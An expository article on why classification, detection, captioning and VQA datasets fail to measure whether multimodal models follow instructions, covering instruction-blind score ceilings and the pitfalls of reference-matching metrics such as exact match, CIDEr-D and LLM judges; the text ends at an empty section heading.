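# Benchmarks for multimodal instruction following, and why standard vision datasets do not test it

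## What it means to follow an instruction about an image

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, and often video, alongside text and answers in text. Someone might upload a photograph of pancakes and ask for a healthier recipe, or a photograph of a shop entrance and ask whether a wheelchair could get through it. To give a useful answer, the model has to understand what the photograph shows and do what the person asked. Computer vision has large public datasets for measuring understanding of images, some well over a decade old, but benchmarks for whether a model follows instructions about them appeared only around 2023.

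### From an image and a text to an answer

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder compresses the image into numerical features, each covering a patch of the image. A connector converts those features into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image and the user's text as one sequence of vectors and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, basing each token on the image, the text and what it has already written. *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) both give this as the typical architecture. Whether the model treats the user's text as a request depends on training, because nothing in the architecture forces it to.

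Training usually starts with pairs of images and captions. The model learns to predict the caption from the image, which ties visual features to words, but if training stops there, the model has mostly learned to describe pictures. The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on many tasks stated in words so that it can carry out newly worded ones. Researchers had already done this with text-only language models. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that most vision systems instead solved a single task, with the instruction implicit in the design. For example, a user can't ask an object detector to do anything except detect objects.

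Liu and colleagues built LLaVA, a model whose connector was a single matrix. To get training data, they gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and object positions for photographs from COCO, a public collection of annotated everyday scenes, and had it write 158,000 samples of conversation, description and reasoning. They then tested LLaVA on 90 questions about 30 photographs, using GPT-4 as the judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. LLaVA reached 85.1% of the score of a reference system that worked from human-made descriptions of the images, compared with 21.5% without instruction tuning.

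That gap is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to say exactly what it measures, because the judge combined helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail into one grade, and the test questions came from the same pipeline as the training data. One of the paper's examples is easier to interpret. When asked what was unusual about a picture of a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle, the earlier model BLIP-2 answered that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab. This answer described the scene, slightly inaccurately, without making the judgement the user had asked for.

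A few weeks later, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) built their data differently in *InstructBLIP*. They reworded 26 existing datasets as instructions, with 10 to 15 phrasings for most tasks, and trained on 13 while holding out the other 13. Where a dataset had only short answers, they added words such as "short" or "briefly" to some of the phrasings so that the model would not learn to answer everything in a word or two. This lets the user ask for a short answer when they want one.

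InstructBLIP compares its instruction-tuned model with a second version trained on the same datasets but without the instructions. The two did about equally well on the 13 datasets they had trained on. On unseen datasets, the instruction-tuned version was clearly ahead, while the other was no better than the BLIP-2 model it started from. For captioning, the version trained without instructions scored higher when given the image alone than with an instruction. So a model can do well on a familiar dataset without having learned to follow instructions.

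### Task, constraints and four outcomes

An instruction is everything the user asks the model to do with the image. It consists of a task and any constraints, which are conditions the answer must meet, such as a length, a format, or something to mention or leave out. For example, a user might give the model a photograph of a banana and the instruction "name the fruit, in one word, in capitals". The task is to name the fruit, and "in one word" and "in capitals" are constraints. As a rough test, a task still makes sense as a request on its own, whereas a constraint such as "in one word" does not.

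Real requests are often less tidy. *VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) collects several hundred of them. In one, the user provides a photograph of a jeep with life advice printed on its spare-wheel cover and asks for a catchy country song title based on that advice. The task is to write a title, and the request adds two constraints. The title must be catchy, which no simple program could check, and it must be based on the advice, which a model can only learn by reading the cover.

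The banana example is better for working through the cases because both its constraints are easy to check. If the model attempts the task, its answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Both constraints met | At least one constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Right content** | BANANA | The fruit on the table is a banana. |
| **Wrong content** | LEMON | It looks like a lemon to me. |

Visual ability is how correctly a model perceives and reasons about what an image shows, so answers in the top row are good and those in the bottom row are bad, whichever column they are in. Instruction adherence is how closely the answer follows the instruction, whether or not its content is correct, so it depends only on the column. "LEMON" misidentifies the fruit in the photograph, but it follows the user's instruction to name a fruit in one word, in capitals. "The fruit on the table is a banana" is true but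 breaks both constraints. Adherence can also be partial, as with "Banana", which is one word but not in capitals.

The table leaves out answers that never attempt the task. "KITCHEN" is true of the photograph and is a single word in capitals, but it fails because the user asked for the fruit. Adherence therefore covers the task as well as the constraints, and a test that checked only word count and capitals would pass "KITCHEN". BLIP-2's reply about the yellow cab failed in the same way.

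A hypothetical example shows why it matters to keep the two measures separate. Suppose that, over 100 such photographs, model A names the right fruit 90 times and meets both constraints 50 times, while model B names the right fruit 60 times and meets both constraints 95 times. A scores far higher on content, and B scores far higher on the constraints. If an answer must name the right fruit and meet both constraints, A scores between 40 and 50 and B between 55 and 60, depending on how the errors overlap. But the combined score alone doesn't show that A mainly fails to follow instructions while B mainly misidentifies fruit, and these problems need quite different fixes.

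The general quality of an answer is also distinct from its adherence to the instruction. People judge general quality when they say which of two replies they prefer, and it includes fluency, tone, helpfulness and detail as well as correctness. A reader might well prefer a friendly paragraph on the ripeness of the banana to "BANANA", even though the paragraph would break both constraints. LLaVA's single grade for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail measures general quality. Adherence contributes to that grade, but nobody can work it out from the total. Detail is an especially poor stand-in for adherence. Dai and colleagues argue that long answers are not always preferable, and they count it as a strength that their model adjusts the length of its answer to what the user wants.

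A wrong answer does not always show whether a model misread the image or failed to follow the instruction. If the instruction is "name the fruit on the left" and the model names the one on the right, it may have misjudged the positions or skipped the words "on the left". The two can also be hard to separate inside the model. InstructBLIP's connector receives the instruction along with the image features, so the wording of the request affects which visual information reaches the language model. When Dai and colleagues stopped giving the connector the instruction in one version, accuracy on illustrated science questions fell from 70.4% to 63.4%. Visual ability and adherence are best understood as two ways of scoring an answer, not necessarily as two separate components of the model.

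### The standard datasets and their metrics

Researchers have long measured visual ability with three kinds of dataset: classification, detection and captioning.

ImageNet is the best-known classification dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its annual challenge, which used 1,000 categories and more than a million photographs, each with one stored label, such as "strawberry". Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's most confident label matches the stored one. The organisers came to prefer top-5, a looser version in which any of five guesses may match, because a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and an algorithm would have no way of knowing which to name. A person in that position would ask, or would have been told. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25%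 in 2017, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that the organisers then retired the classification track.

Detection also requires a model to locate objects by returning boxes, each with a category and a confidence. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced a dataset of 328,000 photographs in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects. The workers used a list of 91 everyday categories, at the level of "dog" rather than "German shepherd". One photograph shows people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage, and its annotations include a box for each person, backpack and suitcase.

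The usual score is mean average precision, which takes a few steps to compute:

1. Measure how well each predicted box fits a real one by dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. A box of 20 by 20 pixels around an object of 10 by 10 scores only 0.25, even though the object is entirely inside it.
2. Count a prediction as correct if this overlap reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and no more confident prediction has already claimed the same object.
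3. Go down the predictions from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall.
4. Take the mean over all categories. COCO's main metric also averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, as *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) sets out.

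COCO also supplies the pictures for captioning. Human writers gave the garage photograph five captions, including "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reports that every writer received the same directions for every picture. These included describing the important parts of the scene, leaving out unimportant details, using at least eight words, and not beginning with "There is". The scoring program compares a model's response with the human captions, which serve as the reference answers.

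CIDEr is one of the main metrics for that comparison. It breaks each caption into sequences of one to four words and gives less weight to sequences that appear in the captions of many different pictures. The score is the average similarity between the weighted sequences in the model's caption and those in each human caption. Chen and colleagues used a variant, CIDEr-D, which limits the credit for repeating words and lowers the score as the model's caption and the human caption differ more in length. A caption ten words longer or shorter than a human one keeps about a quarter of the credit it would otherwise get against that caption.

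Visual question answering comes closer to instruction following, because the text changes from item to item. VQAv2, the standard dataset, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, each with ten human answers. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built it by taking each question in an older dataset and looking for a similar picture with a different answer, so that a model could not answer by guessing from the question alone. They did not always find one. Annotators had trouble with "What color is the banana?", for example, because nearly every banana in the collection was yellow.

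Exact match, the simplest way to score such answers, gives one point if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer and none otherwise. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, notes that "dog" therefore fails when the reference is "dogs". VQAv2 uses a softer rule from the original dataset, which *VQA* (2015) defines as the number of people who gave the same answer divided by three, with a maximum of one. If two of the ten annotators wrote "yellow", a model that answers "yellow" gets two thirds of a point. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and articles. "BANANA" and "banana" therefore earn the same score, and obeying a request for capitals would not change it.

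In 2023, Bitton and colleagues observed that multimodal models were commonly assessed with VQAv2 and COCO captioning, and that much less was known about how they handled ordinary users' open-ended requests. Classification, detection and captioning datasets set the same task for every image, and matching against a reference answer mostly checks content. A year later, Li and colleagues classified 200 benchmarks and listed accurate instruction following as a capability separate from perception and reasoning. What must a benchmark of images and questions contain for a score of 80 to be evidence that a model does what people ask, as well as evidence that it can see?

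## Fixed tasks in classification, detection and captioning datasets

A score of 80 is evidence that a model follows instructions only if a model that ignored them would have scored lower. On the standard vision datasets, it might not have. The argument for this is short:

1. A test of instruction adherence must tell a model that reads the instruction from one that does not.
2. In classification, detection and captioning datasets, the task is the same for every image.
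3. So a model that never reads the instruction can reach the top score on them, and a high score is no evidence of adherence.

The model in the conclusion is instruction-blind, meaning that it processes the image and ignores the instruction. Its visual recognition may be perfect, and its developers may have built one task into its design. It lacks only the ability to answer differently about the same image when the user asks for something different.

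Requiring a test to separate the two models is a modest demand. A doctor learns nothing from a blood test that comes back positive for healthy and ill patients alike, however carefully the laboratory runs it. A test of adherence can measure other things too, but if both models can get full marks, their scores don't measure adherence.

In ImageNet, the task for every image is to name the category. In COCO detection, it is to find every instance of a fixed list of categories. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) reports that COCO pictures contain an average of 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. A user could therefore make many different requests about a typical picture, such as finding the largest bag or everybody facing the camera, but COCO detection contains no such requests. COCO's caption writers also worked from one set of directions.

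To test a multimodal model on one of these datasets, researchers have to put the task into words, but they can do that once and reuse the wording. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gave GPT-4o and two other models the same instruction with every image, telling them to choose one of 1,000 classes, reply with the name alone and no punctuation, guess if uncertain, and never apologise. A model could break any of these constraints, but because they never change, a program with the whole instruction built in would do just as well without reading it.

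### Classifiers, detectors and captioners that read nothing

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no text input. It takes a photograph and returns one of 1,000 categories, so it would return "strawberry" even if the user wanted to know the fruit's colour. Such classifiers nevertheless have the best ImageNet scores. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 31,250 ImageNet photographs. The classifier EVA-02 reached 90.13% accuracy, while GPT-4o, which does read instructions, reached 76.40%. Because a model that cannot receive instructions can outscore one that can, ImageNet accuracy does not measure instruction following.

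Conventional detectors also perform a fixed task. Given the COCO photograph of people loading luggage in a garage, a good detector draws boxes around every person, backpack and suitcase. If a user wanted only the bags still on the ground, it would return the same boxes, most of them unwanted. This failure does not lower its mean average precision, because the evaluation never includes such requests.

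Captioning is a less obvious case, because a picture has no single right caption. But for any picture and its set of human captions, some sentence earns the highest possible CIDEr score. That sentence depends only on the picture and the captions, so a model that never sees the instruction could in principle write it. In the InstructBLIP comparison, the version trained without instructions captioned better from the image alone than with text added.

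Captioning's fixed task is a limitation partly because even a good caption usually omits some of what users might ask about. In an experiment for *VQA*, people who saw a question and a human-written caption, but not the picture, answered 57.47% of questions correctly, compared with 83.30% for people who saw the picture. Bitton and colleagues found a larger gap using GPT-4, which worked from captions in both conditions. On 150 of their instructions, it responded correctly in 91% of cases when a person had written the caption with the instruction in mind, and in 31% when BLIP-2 had captioned the image without seeing the instruction. Some of that gap must arise because BLIP-2 describes images less well than a person does, so the *VQA* experiment is better evidence that captions leave out what users ask about.

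### The highest score an instruction-blind model can reach

How far a test is from this problem can be worked out exactly. Suppose a test has N images, with the same number of instructions for each. An instruction-blind model gives one answer per image, whatever the instruction. For image *i* and answer *a*, let *sᵢ(a)* be the share of that image's instructions for which *a* is correct. The best the model can do is to give the answer with the largest share every time, so its ceiling is the average of those largest shares:

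ceiling = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₐ *sᵢ(a)*

Choosing at random between several answers doesn't help, because an average of several shares is never greater than the largest of them.

With one instruction per image, the largest share is always 1 and the ceiling is 100%. With *k* equally frequent instructions that all need different answers, any one answer is correct for only one of them, and the ceiling is 1/*k*. Take a photograph of three ripe bananas on a blue plate, with four instructions:

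| Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Name the fruit. | banana |
| How many are there? | three |
| What colour is the plate? | blue |
| Is there a knife in the picture? | no |

A model that ignores the instructions gives the same answer in all four cases, so it gets at most one right and can't score above 25%. A model that scores 80% on such a test must be using the instructions. A score of 20% is inconclusive, because the model might be ignoring the instructions or might recognize images poorly.

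The ceiling rises when different questions have the same answer. If the counting and colour questions became "Are the bananas ripe?" and "Is there a plate?", the answer "yes" would be correct twice and the ceiling would be 50%. The benchmark MME also has a 50% ceiling because it asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The ceiling also rises when one instruction is much more common than the others. If nine items in ten say "name the fruit", it is at least 90%.

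Each of the four instructions in the table requires the model to look for something different, so a wrong answer could still be a failure of vision. An alternative is to keep the task the same and change the constraints, by asking for the fruit's name in lower case, in capitals, in Spanish, or spelled backwards. The ceiling is again 25%, provided the scoring program checks capitals, but the model only has to recognise a banana. If it gets only the lower-case item right, its errors on the others are not failures of vision.

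The calculation assumes that one answer cannot satisfy several instructions at once. A scoring program that accepts any response containing the right word would give "three bananas on a blue plate" three marks out of four. So a low ceiling depends on the scoring as well as on the instructions.

### Visual question answering

Visual question answering, however, has varied the question for years. The original dataset has three questions for each of 204,721 COCO photographs. *VQA* reports that an instruction-blind model, which received the image but not the question, scored 28.13%, slightly below the 29.66% for answering "yes" every time. The best model, which received both, scored 57.75%.

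This test separates a model that reads the question from one that does not by a wide margin. The image-only network scored 64.01% on yes/no questions, 0.42% on questions about numbers and 3.77% on the rest, so nearly all its marks came from the yes/no questions. An ideal instruction-blind model would do better because, leaving aside questions on which the annotators disagreed, it could always get one of the three questions about each image right, and more when they share an answer.

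Varying the question tests whether the model gives the fact the user wants. This is part of adherence to instructions, and classification, detection and captioning datasets do not test it. However, the form of the answer hardly varies. The researchers told annotators to give "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and 89.32% of the answers are a single word. About 99% have three words or fewer. The best model picked its answers from the 1,000 most frequent ones, so it could not have produced a list or a full sentence, and the test did not require it to.

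A model can also get answers right without reading the whole question. A program that used only the question's type, without the image, and gave the most common answer for that type scored 37.54%. A network that read the full question but never saw the image scored 50.39%, which raises the separate problem of whether the image was needed.

### Rewriting old datasets as instructions

Another objection is that the old datasets lack only instructions, which can be written. In *MultiInstruct*, Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) took 34 tasks from existing work and derived 28 more from the same material, drawing on 21 datasets. For example, they turned the task of captioning a marked region into the tasks of choosing the right caption for a region and choosing the right region for a caption. Two experts wrote five instructions for each of the 62 tasks. Deriving tasks answers the fixed-task argument directly,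 because the same picture can now come with different requests.

MultiInstruct's clearest result comes from a question-answering task in which the model must reply with a region of the image instead of words. The paper trained OFA, an existing multimodal model, on part of its collection and tested it on nine unseen tasks, including this one. Before the training, OFA scored 0.00% on this task, and its outputs contained no regions. Afterwards it averaged 47.22% across five wordings of the instruction. A version trained with task names in place of instructions still scored 0.00%. In this case a rewritten dataset did reveal a failure to follow instructions, because the instruction required a form of answer that the model did not give by default.

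*MultiInstruct* also introduced a measure called sensitivity, which tracks how much a model's score depends on the wording of the instruction:

sensitivity = average over tasks of (standard deviation of the score across wordings ÷ mean score across wordings)

On the region task, the scores had a standard deviation of 23.08 around a mean of 47.22, which gives a sensitivity (the ratio of the two) of 49%. On questions about text in images, it was only 3%. Training on five wordings per task instead of one cut overall sensitivity from 24.62 to 10.45 and raised the average score from 42.81 to 47.82. Sensitivity to wording matters because users will not phrase their requests the way a test does. But a model that ignores instructions gives the same answers whatever the wording, so it gets the best possible sensitivity, zero, on any task where its mean score is above zero. The measure would need a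 counterpart that rewards a model for changing its answer when the task changes, and Xu and colleagues leave sensitivity across different tasks to future work.

Three other collections of rewritten datasets appeared in 2023. Dai and colleagues tested InstructBLIP on the 13 datasets they had held out of training. *M³IT* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) converted 40 datasets into 2.4 million items with 400 handwritten instructions. *LVLM-eHub* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on 47 datasets. The four collections differ most in how many instructions they use per task.

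| Collection | Instructions used in testing | Main scoring |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiInstruct* | Five per task, each scored separately | Accuracy, or word overlap with a reference answer |
| InstructBLIP's held-out datasets | One per dataset | The usual metric for each dataset |
| *M³IT* | Ten per task, one drawn at random for each item | Word overlap with a reference answer |
| *LVLM-eHub* | Mostly one per dataset | Accuracy, CIDEr and others |

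Using the same instruction for every image in a dataset leaves the task fixed. InstructBLIP received "A short image description:" with every picture in two captioning datasets, and *LVLM-eHub* used "what is written in the image?" for all twelve of its text-reading datasets. Using ten wordings is better practice than using one, but the right answer stays the same because all ten ask for the same thing.

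The task varies across the 47 datasets, but the picture often shows which task is expected. For example, the model should read a tightly cropped shop sign and name the species in a close-up of a flower. A model that could not see the instructions, but had learned to recognise which dataset each picture came from, could do the expected task most of the time. This fails when several datasets share the same photographs, as those built on COCO do, because the picture alone cannot show whether to count, caption or answer a question.

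Scores on unseen datasets can still show that what a model learned in training carries over. InstructBLIP improved on BLIP-2, the model it started from, by an average of 15.0% in relative terms. On one set of questions about videos, the score rose from 16.2% to 25.0% without any training on video. But linking the improvement to instructions required a comparison with a second model trained without them.

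InstructBLIP's results on OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge, show how much scores depend on the way a dataset is rewritten. *LVLM-eHub* reports 60.52% for the model, the best of eight, while *M³IT* reports 7.1 out of 100 for a larger version, the worst of four. The main reason is probably the reference answers. For *M³IT*, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT expand the short original answers into full sentences, which share few words with InstructBLIP's short answers. Yet one of the sample instructions in *M³IT* asks only for "an appropriate response to the question", which a short answer satisfies. The model therefore lost marks for not writing full sentences, although the instruction didn't ask for them. If it had, the low score would have been partly a finding about adherence.

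*LVLM-eHub* also has an online arena, where users put their own requests to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. InstructBLIP was best in five of the datasets' six categories of ability, but it was sixth of eight models in an arena ranking from June 2023. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that InstructBLIP had overfitted to familiar tasks. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. InstructBLIP's Elo rating was 23 points below the leader's, which implies that the leader would win about 53% of votes between the two. Users also vote on general preference, so a taste for longer replies could produce the same ranking.

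Changing the captioning prompt moved one model's CIDEr score on the same dataset from 19.66 to 48.13. This is a more direct sign that these models respond to instructions, though not always well, because a model that ignored the prompt would have scored the same both times. But a swing of that size also means that a score from one fixed prompt depends heavily on the choice of prompt.

### When the question is only how well a model sees

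Fixed tasks are still useful for testing vision. To compare how well two models recognise objects, researchers should keep the task the same, so that differences in score come from differences in recognition. It also makes sense to keep failures to follow instructions out of the results. On six of its 13 held-out datasets, *InstructBLIP* restricts the model's output to a list of candidate answers and takes the most likely one, so the model cannot reply in the wrong form. The models in *M³IT* tended to answer Chinese instructions in English, so the researchers put a short Chinese exchange before each item to encourage answers in Chinese. Both steps are reasonable, but they remove the failures that a test of instruction following would measure.

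Recent work that runs multimodal models on the classic datasets also uses fixed tasks. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ImageNet. GPT-4o scored highest, at 77.20%, and Llama 3.2 lowest, at 49.15%, while a specialist classifier reached 90.94%. For each model and task, the researchers tried several prompts on a small validation set and kept the best one.

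Many of the models failed when asked for the coordinates of a box, so the researchers broke detection into simpler steps. They first had the model list the objects in the picture. Then, for each object, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid, asked which cells contained part of the object, discarded the others and repeated the process on what was left. They also ran specialist detectors through comparable steps to account for the precision lost in the procedure. All the multimodal models still performed worse than the specialists. This is decent evidence of how well the multimodal models locate objects, but it doesn't show why many of them couldn't give coordinates directly, which might have been because of poor localisation or difficulty with the form of the answer.

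Kisel and colleagues come closest to measuring instruction adherence on ImageNet, although that was not their aim. In one set-up, the prompt listed all 1,000 classes and told the model to choose one. Models sometimes named something not on the list. The researchers scored the same answers twice, first counting every off-list answer as wrong, then replacing each one with the class whose name was closest in meaning.

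| Model | Off-list answers count as wrong | Off-list answers mapped to nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40% | 52.66% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86% | 66.74% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14% | 64.31% |
| GPT-4o | 75.40% | 76.40% |

Strict scoring counts an off-list answer as a failure to recognise the object, while mapping removes the penalty for breaking the constraint. The difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. At least 9% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers were off the list but close enough to the right class to be mapped to it. For Qwen3-VL, mapping found the right class for 38.75% of off-list answers. If those made up about 3% of all its answers, then roughly 7% or 8% must have been off the list. Mapping has little effect on the scores of GPT-4o and InternVL3.5.

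LLaVA-OneVision scored even higher, at 62.00%, when the prompt contained no list and the researchers matched its free answer to the nearest class. The photographs were the same, so the model's visual ability cannot explain the difference of almost 19 points from its strict score of 43.40%. The strict score is therefore a poor measure of that ability.

Errors in the dataset account for some of the remaining gap with the specialists. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the photographs and found that 37.9% showed objects from more than one ImageNet class. With the new labels, which accept any of these classes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.40% to 82.36%, while EVA-02's stayed at about 90%. One likely reason is that a classifier trained on ImageNet has learned which object the original labels tend to name. A multimodal model has only the instruction, and "the main object" does not specify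 whether a photograph of a man in sunglasses and a T-shirt should be labelled "sunglasses".

Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, so the numbers are a poor guide to the visual abilities of the best models of late 2026. Newer models may almost always answer with one of the 1,000 listed names. Even always doing so would not prove that they had used the list, because a conventional classifier can output only those names. Testing this would require changing the list. A test could show the strawberry photograph twice, once with "strawberry" among the options and once with "fruit" in its place. A model that ignored the instructions could then get no more than half the answers right.

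## Scoring by matching a reference answer

Varying the instruction removes the problem of the fixed task, but a score also depends on how a program marks the answers. A program that matches answers against a reference can take marks off a correct answer because its form is unexpected. It can also give full marks to an answer that breaks the instruction, because it compares the answer only with the reference and doesn't check it against the instruction.

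### Four worked examples

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) gives an example of exact match going wrong. BLIP-2 was asked which country's flag a picture showed. The annotators had written "usa" and "united states of america", so BLIP-2's answer, "american", scored zero. If the user had also asked for a full sentence, exact match would still give full marks to "USA" and none to "This is the flag of the United States of America".

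The model has to guess how detailed the class label is. If a photograph is labeled "border collie" and the user asks what is in the picture, "dog" is correct but scores zero. If the user asks for a word that a three-year-old would know, "dog" is the better answer, but it still scores zero and "border collie" scores one.

Bounding boxes can be written in several common notations. Suppose a suitcase fills a square from (20, 20) to (120, 120), and the model gives its top left corner, width and height, as 20, 20, 100, 100. A program that reads these numbers as two opposite corners gets a smaller square, from (20, 20) to (100, 100). The overlap is 6,400 pixels out of 10,000, or 0.64, which passes at a threshold of 0.5. If the same suitcase were at (300, 300), the model would write 300, 300, 100, 100. The program would then place the right edge to the left of the left edge, and the overlap would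 be zero, although both replies locate the suitcase perfectly. A program can also be too lenient. If it collects the first four numbers in any reply, it would pass a bare list even when the user had asked for named fields.

CIDEr-D lowers a caption's score when its length differs from that of a human caption. It multiplies the credit by exp(−*d*²/72), where *d* is the difference in words. The human caption "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV" has 11 words. If a user asks for a detailed description for somebody who can't see the picture, and the model writes an accurate one of 31 words, the multiplier is about 0.004. A model that ignored the request and wrote 11 words would lose no credit for length.

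### Class labels at different levels of detail

Researchers have tried several ways to give "dog" some credit. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) has GPT-4 compare the model's noun with the label and give 1.0 for a synonym, 0.8 if either noun is a broader term for the other, and 0 otherwise. *Taxonomy Aware Evaluation of Vision Language Models* (2025) places both on a tree of categories and computes two scores. In the usual definition, hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's categories (the answer itself and everything above it) that also apply to the label. Hierarchical recall is the share of the label's categories that the answer covers. With a simple tree that runs from animal to dog to breed, the scores for a border collie are:

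| Answer | Exact match | GPT-4's grade | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| border collie | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| animal | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| poodle | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Scoring accuracy and detail separately is an improvement because it distinguishes a vague answer from a wrong one. But none of these scores depends on the instruction. The answer "dog" gets the same scores whether the user wanted to know the animal or the breed, even though it succeeds only in the first case.

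*Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets* (Ging, Bravo and Brox, 2024) turns classification datasets into open questions. When a model's answer is too general, the benchmark uses the tree of labels to generate a follow-up question asking for a more specific type. HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering Vqa On Imagenet*, a page of collected published results, lists the paper's figures for one version of BLIP-2. The model's first answers were identical to the ImageNet label in 0.87% of cases and contained the label in 35.49%. When the researchers matched each answer to the class name nearest in meaning, they got the right class in 57.10% of cases. The answers and photographs were the same each time, so the 56-point difference between the lowest and highest scores came from the scoring rule alone.

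The follow-up question raised the nearest-name score to 67.22%, so some of the original errors arose because the first question had not specified how detailed the answer should be. The nearest-name rule assigns every answer to some class, so it will sometimes mark a vague answer correct by chance.

*Fine-R1* (2026) still uses a stricter rule, text inclusion, which requires the label to appear in the reply. In its open-ended tests on aircraft, birds, cars, dogs, flowers and pets, LLaVA-OneVision averaged 12.46%. That average alone doesn't show how many of the replies marked wrong were true but too general.

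### Exact match compared with human judgement

Mañas and colleagues measured how often matching goes wrong in visual question answering. They collected about 22,100 answers that four models gave to questions from three datasets. Five people judged each answer correct or incorrect from the image and the question, without seeing the reference answers. The researchers compared these judgments with the scores from VQAv2's partial-credit rule. At least four of the five people accepted an answer that scored less than half a point in 3,601 cases (16.33%), and rejected an answer that scored more than half a point in only 379 cases (1.72%).

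They then sorted 400 of the missed answers by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In 34.25%, the question had several good answers, such as "What are the sticks for?" asked about a skier. In 27.75%, the answer gave more or less detail than the references or used more words, such as "on the right" for "right". Synonyms accounted for 21%. In 8.25%, the researchers thought the people had been wrong to accept the answer, so the true rate of missed answers is probably a little below 16%.

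Their alternative, LAVE, has a language model grade the answer. The grader receives the question, the reference answers, the answer being graded and eight worked examples, then writes an explanation and a rating from 1 to 3. It does not receive the picture, and adding a caption made little difference. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the human verdicts, multiplied by 100.

| Scoring method | Correlation with human verdicts |
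|---|---|
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 68.91 |
| LAVE with Flan-T5, an open model | 64.99 |
| Matching that tolerates small spelling differences | 63.91 |
| CIDEr | 63.88 |
| VQAv2's rule | 60.13 |
| BERTScore, which compares word vectors | 31.47 |

These models are now old, and the result is useful mainly for comparing ways to match answers. Tolerating spelling differences gives much of the improvement over VQAv2's rule without a language model. Comparing vectors did far worse, probably because phrases such as "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" have similar vectors.

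The benefit of a judge also depends on which model's answers it grades. For BLIP-2 on a dataset with one reference answer per question, the correlation rose from 41.19 under VQAv2's rule to 60.19 with GPT-3.5. But for VQAv2 answers from BLIP, an older model fine-tuned on another question-answering dataset, VQAv2's rule did slightly better, at 84.85 against 83.63. BLIP made more mistakes, and matching is good at rejecting them. GPT-3.5, by contrast, accepted the wrong answer "sink" to the question "What is this kind of sink called?"

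LAVE corrects only one of the two errors, because it is meant to reproduce human judgments of whether an answer is correct. If a user asked for one word and the model gave a correct answer in a full sentence, a judge with LAVE's prompt might well give it full marks. Exact match would reject the sentence, but only because it differs from the reference answer.

### Replies that a program cannot parse

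When a model replies in free text, a program often has to find the answer before comparing it with the reference. Published results rarely include how often this step fails. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which tested classification from examples, is an exception. In one set-up, the model saw one labelled picture from each of five classes and then had to classify a new picture by replying with only the option number. The program took the first standalone number as the answer and counted a reply without one as an error.

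Qwen3-VL followed the instruction almost every time. When the options carried real class names, InternVL3 followed it in 94.0% of cases on bird species and 89.6% on yoga poses, and its accuracy was 83.2% and 45.2%. The published rates of instruction following are needed to calculate how many of its errors formatting could explain. Even if every reply that didn't follow the instruction contained the right choice but was marked wrong because it was unreadable, fixing them all would have raised accuracy to at most 89.2% on birds and 55.6% on poses. Formatting could therefore explain over a third of the errors on birds, but less than a fifth on poses.

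Other results in the same paper show why the rates should accompany every score. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 2.3% on Arabic sign language when it had to think step by step and class names were replaced by numbers. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, and poor vision can hardly explain a score so far below that. More likely, many replies reached the 600-token limit before stating an answer, but Wang and colleagues do not give the cause.

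Kisel and colleagues also reported the share of replies that named something outside their list of 1,000 ImageNet classes. For a sample of 625 photographs, they compared replies that gave the class name with replies that gave its number on the list.

| Model | Names not on the list | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 63.68% | 57.60% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 74.24% | 70.24% |
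| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 64.16% | 48.00% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 42.56% | 7.68% |

Of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list names, 36.29% consisted of words from a class name ("keyboard" for "computer keyboard" would count). Asking for numbers almost eliminated invalid replies. LLaVA-OneVision produced none, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points. It presumably recognised about as many objects as before but failed to match them to their numbers. The answer format can therefore still affect the score when every reply is valid.

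### Training a model to use the expected format

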